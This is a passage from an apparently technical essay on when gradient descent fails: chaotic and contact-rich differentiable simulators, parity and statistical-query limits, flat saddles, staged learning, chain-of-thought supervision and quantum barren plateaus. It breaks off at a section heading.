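Researchers arrived at today's neural networks by trying many designs and keeping the ones that gradient descent could train. Even if only one differentiable program in a thousand were trainable, nearly all published networks could still train well. So the success of gradient descent on neural networks may be poor evidence about differentiable programs in general.

Metz and colleagues describe the difference that this argument relies on. Someone who wants a good language model can replace an architecture that is hard to optimise with an easier one, but a simulation of colliding objects has to keep the actual physics even when it is hard to differentiate. They add that neural networks have surplus parameters and well-understood starting weights, which simulated systems often lack.

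The strongest reply is that the designs are too general for selection to be the whole explanation. Initialisation, normalisation, residual connections and gates all help control the gain, and researchers didn't need a new set for every task. The transformer, designed for translation, also trains well on photographs and protein sequences. If trainability were a rare accident, a design selected on one task would usually fail on the next.

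Controlling the gain also doesn't remove spurious minima. The number-partition function has no long product in its gradient, and gradient descent still gets stuck on it. Selection for usable gradients therefore can't explain why those gradients lead to a low loss. Researchers probably also selected for good landscapes to some extent, without knowing it, by rejecting designs that reached a high loss. But that doesn't explain why the same designs keep working on new data.

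I think the reply succeeds for networks but doesn't extend to every differentiable program.

Simulators are a natural test of how far the success of gradient descent extends, because people write them to reproduce physics rather than to be easy to train.

### Lyapunov exponents and chaos

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially while the state itself stays within bounds. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate of this growth. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) gives the formula, which for large T is

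λ ≈ (1/T) log ‖J_T J_{T−1} … J_1‖

A chaotic system has a positive λ. Its Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is roughly how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

The same product of Jacobians appears in the gradient, so any model that learns to reproduce chaotic behaviour must have exploding gradients, as *Position* (2026) points out. This also limits the trainable designs above, because a network whose gain never exceeds 1 can't be chaotic and so can't fully imitate a system that is.

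The rule x_new = 4x(1 − x) is a simple chaotic system that keeps x between 0 and 1. Its λ is log 2, so the derivative doubles at each step on average. After 50 steps, the derivative of the final value with respect to the starting value is typically about 10¹⁵. This derivative is correct, but since the final value can't change by more than 1, it describes the function only over a distance of about 10⁻¹⁵. A gradient step of any practical size gives an essentially random result.

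Averaging the final value over many nearby starting points gives a much smoother function, but averaging the derivatives is an impractical way to find its slope. The derivatives have a spread of about 10¹⁵, and the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so getting within 1 of the right slope would take roughly 10³⁰ samples.

Metz and colleagues found this pattern in realistic systems, including Ant, a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a neural network. The loss was a smooth function of the network's weights over a few time steps but jagged over many. Averaging over random seeds smoothed it again, but the variance of the gradient still grew exponentially with the number of steps. Training with gradients through 400 steps never produced a useful controller, despite an extensive search over training settings.

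The explosion depended on where training started. When Metz and colleagues multiplied the controller's initial weights by 0.01, many of the Jacobian's eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the gradient did not explode. But they note that optimisation tends to move towards the unstable regions, which are often the interesting ones.

They also differentiated through the training of a small digit classifier to improve the optimiser that trained it. At some optimiser settings the variance of the gradient grew only modestly, and at others it exploded. This result is less general than the one for the robot, because they chose the plotted direction from ten candidates to highlight the instability, and many random directions were smooth.

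In a third system, discs of two sizes settled into a crowded box, and the aim was to adjust the diameter of the smaller discs. After 256 steps, the energy varied greatly between random starting arrangements, especially for small diameters, but the average energy was well behaved. Earlier work had tuned the same diameter successfully by starting near a stable packing, where small changes didn't affect the final arrangement.

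### Contact and stiffness

Collisions are a common source of chaos. Suppose a tiny ball hits a round post with a radius of 5 centimetres head-on. Shifting its path sideways by a small distance of δ metres changes its direction after the bounce by 2δ/0.05 = 40δ radians, so a metre later it is 41δ metres from its original path. After six such bounces, the original difference has grown by a factor of more than four billion.

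Systems without contact can be just as difficult. Gillen and Byl (2022), in *Leveraging Reward Gradients For Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Physics Simulations*, plotted the reward for an Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that touches nothing, and found a similarly rough landscape.

Contact can also make a gradient estimate wrong without making it noisy. Suppose a thrown ball scores 1 if it clears a wall and 0 if it doesn't. If the throws vary randomly, the average score rises smoothly with the intended speed. But the derivative of the score is zero for every individual throw, so averaging the derivatives gives zero. If the simulator replaces the jump with a very steep slope, the average derivative becomes correct in principle, but so few throws land on the slope that a typical batch contains none.

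Some methods combine simulator gradients with gradient-free estimates and give more weight to whichever has less variance. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) notes that this can fail when the simulator gradient has an undetected bias. In the ball example, a batch of zero gradients has no variance, so it would receive all the weight.

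Stiff materials cause a different error. Many simulators find each new state by solving an equation approximately, in a limited number of iterations, then compute the gradient as if the solution were exact. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, measured the effect on a chain of 24 masses joined by very stiff springs. With one to ten iterations, the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the true derivative of the computation was between 0.1 and 0.3, so the two were nearly perpendicular.

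How much this matters depends on the task. Shu and colleagues used a simulator with four passes per step to fit the springs of a softer chain to a target from a fully solved simulation. After 120 steps of gradient descent, the true derivative had reduced the loss to 0.2 per cent of its initial value, and the approximate one only to 46 per cent. When the target came from the same four-pass simulator, the two derivatives worked about equally well.

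Rounding can also change the direction of the gradient. In another test on a chain, switching from double to single precision changed the loss by at most about two parts in ten thousand over 80 steps, but the cosine between the two gradients dropped to 0.79.

### Shorter windows and clipping

The simplest remedy is truncation, which cuts the product of Jacobians every few steps. This biases the gradient, because it leaves out effects that take longer than one window to appear. When Metz and colleagues tried truncation on Ant, it usually learned to lunge a small distance and stay on its feet with short windows, and training failed with long ones. Ant learned to walk only with window lengths in a narrow range in between.

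Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), a method from 2022, adds a second network that estimates the rewards after the window ends. This restores some of the missing information, but errors in the estimate become errors in the gradient.

Gradients can explode even over short windows. *∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to imitate 40 motion recordings, and exploding gradients stopped every SHAC run within minutes. One cause was crossed feet. When the simplified shapes representing the feet were nearly parallel, a single control step could amplify the gradient by a factor of up to 3.6 × 10⁸.

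These explosions turned out to be rare. In a batch of 131,072 gradient samples from the same simulator and task, *∇PO* (2026) found that the largest was 2.2 billion times the median, but 99.9 per cent were of ordinary size. The usual form of clipping shrinks the whole batch by one factor, so a single extreme sample reduces all the others to almost nothing. ∇PO instead limits each sample to three times the median, and every run collapsed without this change.

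The table compares results on the 40 recordings, where a higher score means closer imitation. PPO, the standard method in robotics for training without differentiating the simulator, uses only the rewards. InstantTrack trains a neural network to predict the simulator's behaviour and takes gradients through that network.

| Method | Score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.72 | 6 hours |
| SHAC, with its explosion check relaxed | 0.82 | 3 hours |
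| InstantTrack | 0.89 | 2.6 hours |
| ∇PO's method | 0.93 | 78 minutes |

∇PO's method passed PPO's six-hour score after 1.5 minutes. It also reached 80 per cent of the peak score sooner than PPO on 14 of 16 standard control tasks. These results are good evidence against the strongest form of the selection argument, since the physics included full contact and nobody had chosen it for trainability. But the windows on the humanoid covered only 64 control steps, or 1.28 seconds. Lu and Chen also point out that imitation suits exact gradients, because the reward nearly always indicates which way to move.

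### Stopped gradients

Another remedy removes part of each Jacobian instead of shortening the product. When a network N controls a simulator S, each step computes S(x, N(x)). The state x affects the next state directly through the physics and indirectly through the network's response. *Stabilizing Backpropagation Through Time to Learn Complex Physics* (Schnell and Thuerey, 2024) keeps the direct part and stops the gradient through the network's input. Conservation laws often limit how much the product of the remaining parts can grow or shrink.

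In a quantum control task, the size of the ordinary gradient varied by more than 35 orders of magnitude during training, while the modified one stayed steady. No run with the ordinary gradient solved that task. On a task where a moving cart had to swing up several poles, 24 runs succeeded with the modified gradient and 7 with the ordinary one.

However, the modified update is no longer the gradient of any function, so following it can lead to circling around a minimum. In a two-variable example, Adam kept circling without converging. Schnell and Thuerey reduce this problem by changing only those parameters for which the modified and ordinary gradients have the same sign, which requires a second backward pass. They did not test the method on tasks with a lot of contact.

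Gradients through many steps are sometimes not very important. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to predict fluids and other physical systems over many steps. Networks trained with full gradients through time were the most accurate, but networks trained without them came close. Much of the benefit of training over many steps came from exposing the networks to the states that their own errors produced.

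### Smoothing and gradient-free search

Randomised smoothing replaces the derivative at one state with its average over nearby states. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it only during hard contact, when the force on a humanoid's foot exceeds 400 newtons. The simulator then runs ten copies of the robot with slightly different foot positions and velocities, and continues from their average.

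With this method, the robot learned four motions from less than a tenth as many samples as PPO needed, while plain SHAC stalled. It tracked running and fighting motions more accurately than with PPO and was about as accurate on the other two, although under PPO's jump controller the robot never left the ground. The controllers also worked on a physical robot. The method needs extra computation and memory for the copies, and the size of the perturbations has to be tuned.

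Softening the contact itself is simpler, but the controller then learns the wrong physics. Aditya and colleagues trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in another. The robot fell in all 20 tests after training with the softest contact setting, but never fell after training with the stiffest.

Gradient-free search also smooths the loss, but uses only its values. A simplified version of an example from Metz and colleagues shows why this can take fewer samples than averaging derivatives. Let the loss be (x/10)² + 0.1 sin(1000x), a wide bowl with tiny ripples. At x = 5 the bowl has a slope of 0.1, but the ripples have slopes of up to 100. If we average derivatives at random points nearby, it takes about 500,000 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the bowl's slope. If we instead estimate the slope by comparing the loss at pairs of points about 0.3 on either side of x, it takes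 fewer than ten pairs, because the ripples are steep but change the loss by at most 0.1.

The drawback is that the number of evaluations grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Gradients and gradient-free search can also work together. Gillen and Byl ran many gradient searches in parallel and used the best results to choose the next starting points. On the Acrobot, the combination earned an average reward of 3,053, compared with 2,456 for gradients alone, 626 for gradient-free search alone and 405 for PPO.

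For some chaotic systems, shadowing methods can recover a useful gradient by finding a nearby trajectory that doesn't diverge when the parameters change. *Unlocked Backpropagation using Wave Scattering* (2026) tests a shadowing method on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection. Over 23.5 Lyapunov times, the ordinary gradient grew to about 68 million, while the shadowing gradient stayed near 1 and recovered the system's three parameters to within about 3.5 per cent. These methods must solve for the whole trajectory at once, and many assume that the system's long-run averages don't depend on where it starts.

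Smoothing has little effect if the perturbations are too small to reach a region with a useful slope. When a robot's hand is 20 centimetres from a box, moving the hand by a centimetre doesn't affect the box, so the gradient of the box's position is zero. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) adds artificial contact forces that act at a distance, but only in the backward pass, so the simulated motion stays realistic. The resulting update can move the hand towards the box, but as Shu and colleagues note, it need not be the gradient of the actual loss, so the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply.

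## Targets whose gradient carries almost no information

In a chaotic simulation, the gradient is often too large to use. Gradient descent can also fail when the gradient has an ordinary size and a computer can calculate it exactly. For some families of targets, the gradient is almost the same no matter which member the program is supposed to learn.

The standard example is the parity of an unknown subset of bits. Each input is a string of d random bits, and its label y depends on the bits in a fixed subset of the d positions. The label is −1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the subset is {1, 3}, the input 110 has the label −1 and the input 111 has the label 1. The learner has to predict the labels of new inputs without being told which of the 2ᵈ possible subsets determines them.

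In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to learn parities of d bits. The networks had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU nodes, which is more than enough to compute any such parity. Their accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d increased. At about d = 30, they did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time.

### The variance bound

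Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain this failure by working out how much the gradient depends on the target. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, and ∇f(x) the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. If the loss is ½(f(x) − y)², averaged over all inputs, its gradient is

E[f(x)∇f(x)] − E[y∇f(x)]

where E means the average over inputs. The target appears only in the second term. For a single weight, let g(x) be the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The target then contributes E[y g(x)], the correlation between g and the hidden parity.

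No function can correlate strongly with many parities at once. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their product averages to zero. If we treat functions of the input as vectors, the parities are therefore perpendicular to one another, and each has length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length. The squared correlations of g with all 2ᵈ parities therefore add up to at most E[g²], and their average is at most E[g²]/2ᵈ. Adding this up over all the weights gives

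variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ᵈ

where G² is the average of ‖∇f(x)‖².

With d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/√(2³⁰), or about 0.00003G. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of B random examples, and when the errors are around 1, the noise in this estimate is about G/√B. Reducing the noise to the size of the target-dependent part takes about a billion examples, which is also the number of different inputs. With d = 10, it takes only about a thousand. Beyond about d = 48, the target-dependent part is smaller, relative to G, than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

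The bound holds for every differentiable model and every setting of its weights, so a wider or deeper network doesn't help unless it makes G exponentially larger. However, the bound applies to the average over all 2ᵈ targets. A few targets, such as parities of one or two bits, can still have a strong signal, but most are parities of about half the bits.

The gradient can carry almost no information even when the target is smooth, so discreteness isn't the cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a similar theorem by Ohad Shamir about targets such as cos(v·x), where x is a vector of d real numbers drawn from a smooth distribution and v is a hidden vector of length r. The gradient's variance across possible directions of v shrinks exponentially as d and r grow.

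Parity can still be easy to fit on a fixed training set. In an experiment from *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018), each input was a picture of a 13 × 13 grid whose squares were black with probability ½, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers of 128 nodes learned the labels of 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones.

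This result is consistent with the convergence theorems for over-parameterised networks. Those theorems concern the loss on a fixed training set that the network can memorise, while the variance bound concerns the loss averaged over all inputs. A language model that sees most of its training text only once is closer to the second case, because it can't lower its loss on new text by memorising old text.

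### Solving parity by elimination

Parity isn't a hard problem for every method. Let cᵢ be 1 if position i is in the hidden subset and 0 otherwise. Each labelled example then gives a linear equation in which only odd and even matter, so 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose 110 and 011 both have an odd parity and 111 has an even one:

c₁ + c₂ = 1
c₂ + c₃ = 1
c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives c₃ = 1, so c₂ = 0 and c₁ = 1, and the subset is {1, 3}. This is Gaussian elimination, the method that schools teach for simultaneous equations. It needs slightly more than d examples and about d³ operations. For d = 30, that is about 40 examples and 27,000 operations, and a computer can do this in well under a second.

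Gradient descent's failure on noiseless parity therefore comes from the method, not the problem. If each label is flipped at random with a fixed probability below ½, elimination stops working because a single wrong equation can spoil the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a running time of 2^(O(d/log d)) steps for a well-known algorithm for this noisy version, which is much faster than trying every subset but still far from polynomial.

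### Statistical queries

Elimination works because it combines exact facts about individual examples, whereas a full gradient contains only averages. Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model, which makes this difference precise. The learner chooses a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1. It then receives the average of q over the data, with an error of at most τ, but never sees an individual example.

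The argument behind the variance bound also limits these queries. Since the label y is always 1 or −1, any q can be written as a(x) + y b(x), and only the second term depends on the target. At most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or more with b, and the same answer is within the tolerance for all the others. With τ = 0.001, one query can detect at most a million parities. There are about 10³⁰ parities on 100 bits, so finding the right one could take about 10²⁴ queries.

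Each entry of a gradient is an average over the data, so gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients is a statistical query method. Zhao describes a version that adds random noise of size s to every weight at each step. A statistical query learner can reproduce a run of T steps on a network with p weights, with a probability of failure of at most δ, if its tolerance is about

δs/(T√p)

Suppose a network with a million weights trains for a million steps with s = 0.001. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁴ is enough to reproduce the run with a 1 per cent chance of failure. The run then amounts to 10¹² queries. Each query can detect at most 10²⁸ parities, so the whole run can detect at most 10⁴⁰. With 200 bits there are about 10⁶⁰ parities, so the run has almost no chance of finding the right one.

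Similar limits apply to targets that look much more natural than parity. Zhao describes a family of networks with one hidden layer of m nodes and Gaussian inputs. To learn this family, a method that relies on correlations with the labels needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows as d to a power proportional to log m. The hard networks in the proof contain a hidden, parity-like pattern of signs, and their positive and negative output weights nearly cancel. Gradient descent may therefore fail to learn labels even when a small network produced them.

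### The loophole for small batches

SGD with a batch size of one computes each gradient from a single example, so the statistical query bounds don't apply to it directly. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a family of targets from examples, then SGD with a batch size of one can also learn it in polynomial time, on a network of polynomial size. Parity is one such family, and the result still holds if the gradients contain a moderate amount of noise.

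The proof depends on specially chosen starting weights. Abbe and Sandon set up the network so that each SGD update carries out part of another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination for parity, with some of the weights serving as its memory. The starting weights don't depend on the hidden target, and a computer can construct them in polynomial time.

The same trick fails for large batches, whatever the starting weights. For noisy gradient descent with batch size m, Abbe and Sandon prove that the share of wrong predictions is at least

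½ − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here σ is the size of the noise, and J is the total size of the gradient steps when the labels are random. C is the cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets. For random parities it is 2⁻ᵈ, which is negligible for large d. If J/σ is 10, the formula guarantees at least 49 per cent errors only when the batch has about 10¹² examples. With one example per batch (m = 1), it guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore separates SGD from full gradient descent, but it implies little about batches of ordinary size.

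Practitioners choose starting weights at random rather than using weights like these. A random start treats all input positions alike, so each subset is as hard to learn as a typical subset of the same size. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that random starting weights are enough to make SGD fail on such targets, even without added noise. Their theorem shows that a proof of SGD's limits must assume something about noise, batch size or starting weights.

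### Tree tensor networks

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether parity has a loss full of spurious local minima, using tree tensor networks, a class of models simple enough to analyse completely.

In a tree tensor network, each node receives vectors from the nodes below it and passes one vector to the node above. A node's output is linear in each input separately, but the node multiplies its inputs together, so the whole network isn't linear. For example, xy is linear in x if y is fixed and linear in y if x is fixed. If every node had only one input, the tree would be a chain, and the model would be a deep linear network.

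The nodes in these networks can act as logic gates. We represent the bit 0 as the vector (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1). A node with two inputs and one output then has eight parameters, W_abc, where a and b are the input bits and c is the output bit. Setting W_abc to 1 when c is the correct output for a and b, and to 0 otherwise, produces any two-input gate. With "exclusive or" gates, which output 1 when exactly one input is 1, a tree of n − 1 nodes computes the parity of n bits. A tree for eight bits has seven nodes and 56 parameters. Gates can also ignore one or both of their inputs, so the same tree can compute the parity of any subset of the bits.

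Tree tensor networks are a better test than the models in most earlier proofs because they can compute every parity, so the statistical query bounds apply to them just as they do to neural networks. Deep linear networks, one of those earlier models, can compute only linear functions, none of which is hard to learn.

Furman and colleagues nevertheless proved that every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum, with a loss of zero. A parameter setting is minimum-norm if no other setting that gives the same outputs has a smaller sum of squares. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) is a minimum-norm way to produce an output of 1, but (2, ½) is not. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps stays at minimum-norm settings if it starts at one. From every non-optimal setting, minimum-norm or not, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises.

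The theorem covers every target the tree can represent exactly, including the hard ones. It also assumes a squared loss averaged over all inputs and a network without loops. Furman and colleagues show that spurious local minima can appear if these conditions are relaxed arbitrarily. They checked the main theorem in Lean.

### A very flat saddle point

Furman and colleagues propose that very flat saddle points, rather than bad minima, slow gradient descent down. They prove that at any stationary point that isn't a global minimum, some node is rank-deficient, meaning the network is using fewer dimensions than it has and a smaller network could produce the same outputs.

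Their example is the parity of all n bits, with every parameter set to ½. Every input then produces the output (½, ½), and the loss is 1/8. The loss is so flat at this point because many nodes have to change before the output has any correlation with the parity. Each of the n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree takes two bits as input, but at this setting its output depends on neither. If even one of these nodes stays unchanged, the tree's output doesn't depend on that node's two bits and so has no correlation with the parity. The top node also has to change, because its two outputs are identical. The loss can therefore fall only through a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes.

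In symbols, if θ is a nearby setting at a distance r from this point, θ₀, then

L(θ) ≥ L(θ₀) − C r^(n/2 + 1)

for some constant C. By the convention in the paper, this is a saddle of order at least n/2. With 32 bits, the exponent is 17, so moving a distance of 0.1 can lower the loss by at most 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant. The origin is equally flat for a chain of 17 weights, and as an earlier section showed, a chain of only ten can take gradient descent tens of millions of steps. The theorems about escaping strict saddles don't apply here, since the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

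The proofs show that a model can contain targets that gradient descent can't learn in polynomial time and still have no minimum-norm spurious minima. They don't show that this saddle causes the failure. Furman and colleagues don't prove that gradient descent passes close to it from a typical start, and they only conjecture that other hard targets have similar saddles. They call the saddle "halfway" learned, although the model's output there is the same for every input. The target in the example is a single known function, which a programmer could build in from the start, while the statistical query bound is about an unknown subset.

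Parity is a serious problem for any explanation of training that relies only on the absence of bad minima, because such an explanation would also predict that gradient descent learns parity. A downhill path to the solution isn't enough if its slope is too small to detect. The spin-glass model in an earlier section has a similar defect, because its landscape is the same for real labels as for random ones. A full explanation has to include some property of the targets that people train networks on.

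### Partial answers that already help

One possible reason gradient descent can learn real targets is that parts of them are useful on their own. In their 2018 paper, Abbe and Sandon give the example of recognising an object in a photograph. The object is correlated with whether the photograph was taken outdoors, which in turn is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to compute something slightly correlated with that pixel, and gradient descent can start from that correlation.

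Parity has no such clues. If the hidden subset has ten bits, any nine of them give no information about the label. Parity differs from other logic gates even with two bits. If the label is "x₁ and x₂", x₁ is always 1 when the label is true, but only a third of the time when the label is false. If the label is the parity of x₁ and x₂, x₁ is 1 half the time in both cases. Furman and colleagues cite work by Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz that uses such correlations to distinguish parities from the logic circuits that gradient descent can learn.

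Abbe and Sandon believe this account of real images but did not measure it. It fits the fact that very simple models do much better than chance on standard data. A linear classifier on raw pixels labels roughly 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while guessing would get 10 per cent. Similarly, a language model can lower its loss by learning how common each word is, and then which words tend to follow one another, long before it can follow an argument.

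### Hidden progress on sparse parities

The gradient for a parity of only a few bits carries a weak signal instead of almost none. In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues studied networks learning the parity of k bits out of n, where k is small. The accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that the weights had been moving towards the solution all along, so SGD had not found the right bits by random search.

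The reason is easiest to see for a single ReLU node. Suppose the input is 31 bits, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of four of them. If the node starts with a weight of 1 on every bit, the derivative of its output with respect to the weight on xᵢ is xᵢ when the bits add up to more than zero, and 0 otherwise. The correlation of this derivative with the label is about −0.0025 for the four relevant bits and about 0.0003 for the other 27. Each gradient step therefore changes the relevant weights about nine times as much as the others, although accuracy doesn't visibly improve until the relevant weights clearly differ from the rest.

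About 80,000 examples are enough to reduce the noise in this derivative to the size of the signal. For a random subset of the 31 bits, the variance bound suggests that about two billion are needed. But this advantage disappears quickly as k grows, because the number of steps rises roughly as n to a power proportional to k. The statistical query bound grows in a similar way, so SGD is close to optimal among methods of this kind.

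### Functions that can be learned in stages

A target with many interacting inputs can still be easy if it contains simpler terms that lead up to the complicated ones. Compare two functions of bits written as 1 and −1:

x₁x₂x₃x₄
x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

If each bit is written as ±1, the target x₁x₂x₃x₄ is a parity of four bits. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ contains the same parity, but gradient descent can find x₁ first because that term is correlated with a single input. Suppose a hidden node outputs φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where φ is a smooth, curved function. When w₁ and w₂ are both zero, the derivative with respect to w₂ is a constant times x₂, which has no correlation with the target. Once w₁ has grown, the derivative also contains a multiple of x₁x₂, which is one of the target's terms. Gradient descent can therefore learn the dependence on x₂ after x₁, and then on x₃ and x₄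 in the same way.

In 2023 Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz defined a measure of this called leap complexity. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term of the target introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 4 for the first function above and 1 for the second. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ it is 2, because the second term introduces both x₂ and x₃.

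They conjecture that SGD needs about d^max(leap, 2) steps when the target depends on only a few of the d inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is about 10¹² steps for the first function and about a million for the second. They prove a version of this for Gaussian inputs and networks with one hidden layer, under technical assumptions about how SGD runs. In the proof, training moves from one saddle to the next, and the network starts using new inputs at each.

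Leap complexity makes precise the idea that easy parts of a problem help with harder ones. But nobody knows how to calculate it for photographs or text, because the input variables depend strongly on one another and the target function is unknown.

### Supplying the intermediate steps

If a target doesn't contain easy stages, a teacher can sometimes add them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed networks several small pictures at once, each with a line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. Networks trained only on this label learned much more slowly as the number of pictures grew, until they made no visible progress. Networks that also received the slope of each line learned far faster. The researchers trained them for 2,500 steps, compared with 20,000 for the others.

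Language models can write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Kim and Suzuki (2024) analysed a simplified version of this in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, using the parity of k hidden bits out of d. They divided the problem into a tree of steps, each of which multiplies two earlier values, again written as 1 and −1. With k = 8, four steps multiply the bits in pairs, two multiply those results in pairs, and a seventh multiplies the last two values to give the answer.

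If the loss includes only the final answer and k is proportional to d, no method that uses slightly inaccurate gradients can learn the parity of k of the d input bits in a polynomial number of steps. This holds even when the training set is finite but very large. When the training data includes the correct intermediate values, a one-layer transformer learns the parity in a single gradient update. Each step of the parity computation then involves only two unknown positions. With d = 64, there are 2,016 pairs of input bits but about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets of size 32.

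Kim and Suzuki make the transformer's task much easier by giving it a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their product. The transformer only has to learn which positions to combine, and the intermediate labels provide much of that information. In a harder version, the model generates its own intermediate values during training. The number of training steps still grows only logarithmically, but the model needs extra data to check whether those values are reliable.

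So learning parity with worked steps is a different and much easier problem than learning it without them. This is one reason training on worked solutions can help a language model more than training on answers alone. Such training requires a person who knows a suitable way to break the problem into steps, or a model that can find one.

### Is deep learning a search for programs?

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) proposes a broader account of what real targets have in common. It argues that networks succeed because training is a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a solution that combines small operations, each with only a few inputs. Many real problems have solutions of this form, so a method that favours them would work on many kinds of data.

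The best evidence comes from networks whose internal workings researchers have examined. In one example, a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 from a fraction of the possible sums. It first memorised the training examples and did badly on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the rest rose suddenly, and researchers found that its weights contained a method based on sines and cosines. In an image network, researchers have also found wheel and window detectors that feed into a car detector.

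Parity is a problem for this hypothesis because a tree of "exclusive or" gates computes it with a very short program made of small operations, yet gradient descent can't find that program. Commenters on *Deep learning as program synthesis* pointed this out, and Furman agreed that there is a substantial gap between gradient descent and an ideal learner that favours simple programs. He also cited pseudorandom functions, which are short programs whose outputs look random. If a polynomial-time method could learn these, it could also break widely used cryptography. Simplicity therefore can't be enough by itself, and the program also needs parts that gradient descent can find one at a time, as in functions with a small leap.

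Another commenter objected that a trained network is already a program and that all networks with the same design have the same length, so the claim should be about simple functions, not short programs. Furman replied that the weights determine an "effective program", which can be much simpler than the network if many nodes are inactive or redundant. Two networks that compute the same function can have different effective programs, and training can change them in different ways. The distinction is reasonable, but Furman acknowledges that nobody has precisely defined an effective program.

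The same commenter pointed out that architecture and data augmentation both affect how well a network generalises. A general preference for simple programs doesn't obviously explain this. Without a definition of an effective program, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis. The dissected networks show that gradient descent sometimes finds compact algorithms, but not that this is why training works in general.

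### Barren plateaus

Quantum computing has a related problem. Gradient descent can reduce a loss by adjusting a quantum circuit's parameters, such as the angles through which it rotates its qubits. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues proved that for circuits that are random enough, the variance of the gradient across parameter settings shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. They called the resulting flat regions of the loss barren plateaus. The gradient there is close to zero at almost every setting, whereas the gradient for parity can be large but hardly depends on the target.

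A circuit with no interaction between its qubits is enough to show the effect. Suppose there are n qubits, each rotated by its own angle θⱼ, and the goal is for every qubit to give the result 0. Qubit j does so with probability cos²(θⱼ/2), so the loss is

L = 1 − cos²(θ₁/2) cos²(θ₂/2) … cos²(θₙ/2)

The derivative with respect to θ₁ is ½ sin θ₁ times the other n − 1 factors. If the angles are random, its variance is (1/8)(3/8)^(n−1), so with 50 qubits the derivative typically has a magnitude of about 10⁻¹¹.

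This loss has no spurious local minima, because every stationary point is either a global minimum, where the loss is 0, or a global maximum, where it is 1. But a quantum computer has to estimate the loss by running the circuit repeatedly and counting how often all the qubits give 0. The average probability of this result from random angles is 2⁻⁵⁰, so a trillion runs would probably not produce this result even once. A larger step size can't help, because it would also amplify the measurement noise.

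We can solve the problem in this example by changing the loss to the average of the n qubits' separate failure probabilities, instead of requiring all the qubits to succeed together. The global minimum stays the same, but each derivative becomes (sin θⱼ)/(2n). With 50 qubits, its typical size is about 0.007, large enough to detect with only tens of thousands of runs. Marco Cerezo and colleagues proved in 2021 that losses based on a few qubits at a time also avoid barren plateaus in a class of shallow circuits where the qubits interact. Deep random circuits have barren plateaus even with such losses.

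Designing circuits to avoid barren plateaus may remove the reason for using a quantum computer. In 2023 Cerezo and colleagues argued that the structure that keeps gradients large in many of these circuits also lets an ordinary computer simulate them, sometimes with initial measurements from a quantum computer.

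## Gradient descent on discrete programs and integer problems

Gradient descent cannot directly choose between two instructions in a program, because there are no intermediate values and so no gradient to follow. The usual remedy is to let the program choose at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly, so that gradient descent can adjust them to lower the average loss. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 at the end gives an ordinary program.

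Suppose one line of a program must either add 1 to its input or double it, and the program should turn 3 into 6. If the line doubles with probability p, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − p. If we use this probability as the loss, its slope with respect to p is −1 everywhere, so gradient descent raises p to 1, which already gives a discrete program without rounding. Trying both options would be quicker here, so the method is useful only when there are many choices, and in those cases it can fail.

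### Mixtures and rounding

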